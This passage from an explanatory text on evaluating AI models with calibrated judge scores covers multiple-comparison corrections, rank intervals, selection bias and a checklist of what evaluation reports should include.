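Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and the evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would look different by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a margin has to exceed about 3.3 standard errors instead of 2. For the same margin to reach that threshold, the evaluator needs about 2.7 times as many reference scores.

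Arawjo considers Bonferroni too strict for p-values when the comparisons share cases. With at least 30 items, Arawjo instead recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for the correlation between comparisons. For intervals, Arawjo recommends the Šidák procedure, which widens them so that they all contain their true margins simultaneously 95% of the time.

Such simultaneous intervals also give intervals for ranks. If model A is one of ten models, and three are clearly better than it and two clearly worse, A ranks between fourth and eighth. Bassett and colleagues found three significantly separated groups on raw S3: six models at the top, four below them, and the ward doctors last. If those separations survive a correction for multiple comparisons and no others do, each of the top six ranks between first and sixth. Arawjo's software uses *rank bands* to group models that the data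 cannot separate. These bands show ties but are not formal intervals for ranks.

Picking the highest-scoring model adds another bias. That model is more likely than the others to have had good luck, so its lead tends to be smaller in a new sample. *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends emphasising comparisons chosen in advance. A hospital that only wants to know whether GPT-5.1 is better than GPT-5 Mini doesn't need to correct for the other 44 comparisons.

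### What to report

A reader can judge a small margin only if the report includes enough to recalculate it:

- **Scores:** raw and calibrated averages side by side, with the number of missing outputs and how the evaluator treated them. The hospital study does this well.
- **Map:** the calibrated value of each raw score and the number of reference scores behind it. A chart of the curve is harder to reuse.
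- **Calibration sample:** how the evaluator chose it and how many outputs came from each model. Rouillard and colleagues' breakdown is what reveals that the panels never graded four of the ten ranked models.
- **Residuals:** each model's average residual with an interval, and a clear statement when a model has none.
- **Margins:** an interval for each comparison that matters, calculated on shared cases. Intervals for the two averages cannot replace it, because they can overlap even when the paired margin is clearly different from zero.
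- **Sources of error:** whether the intervals include the sampling of cases, repeated grading, the map and differences in residuals. Fiedler asks for this in a checklist for judge-based evaluations, and advises weakening the claim when the checks look bad instead of picking the method with the most favourable estimate.
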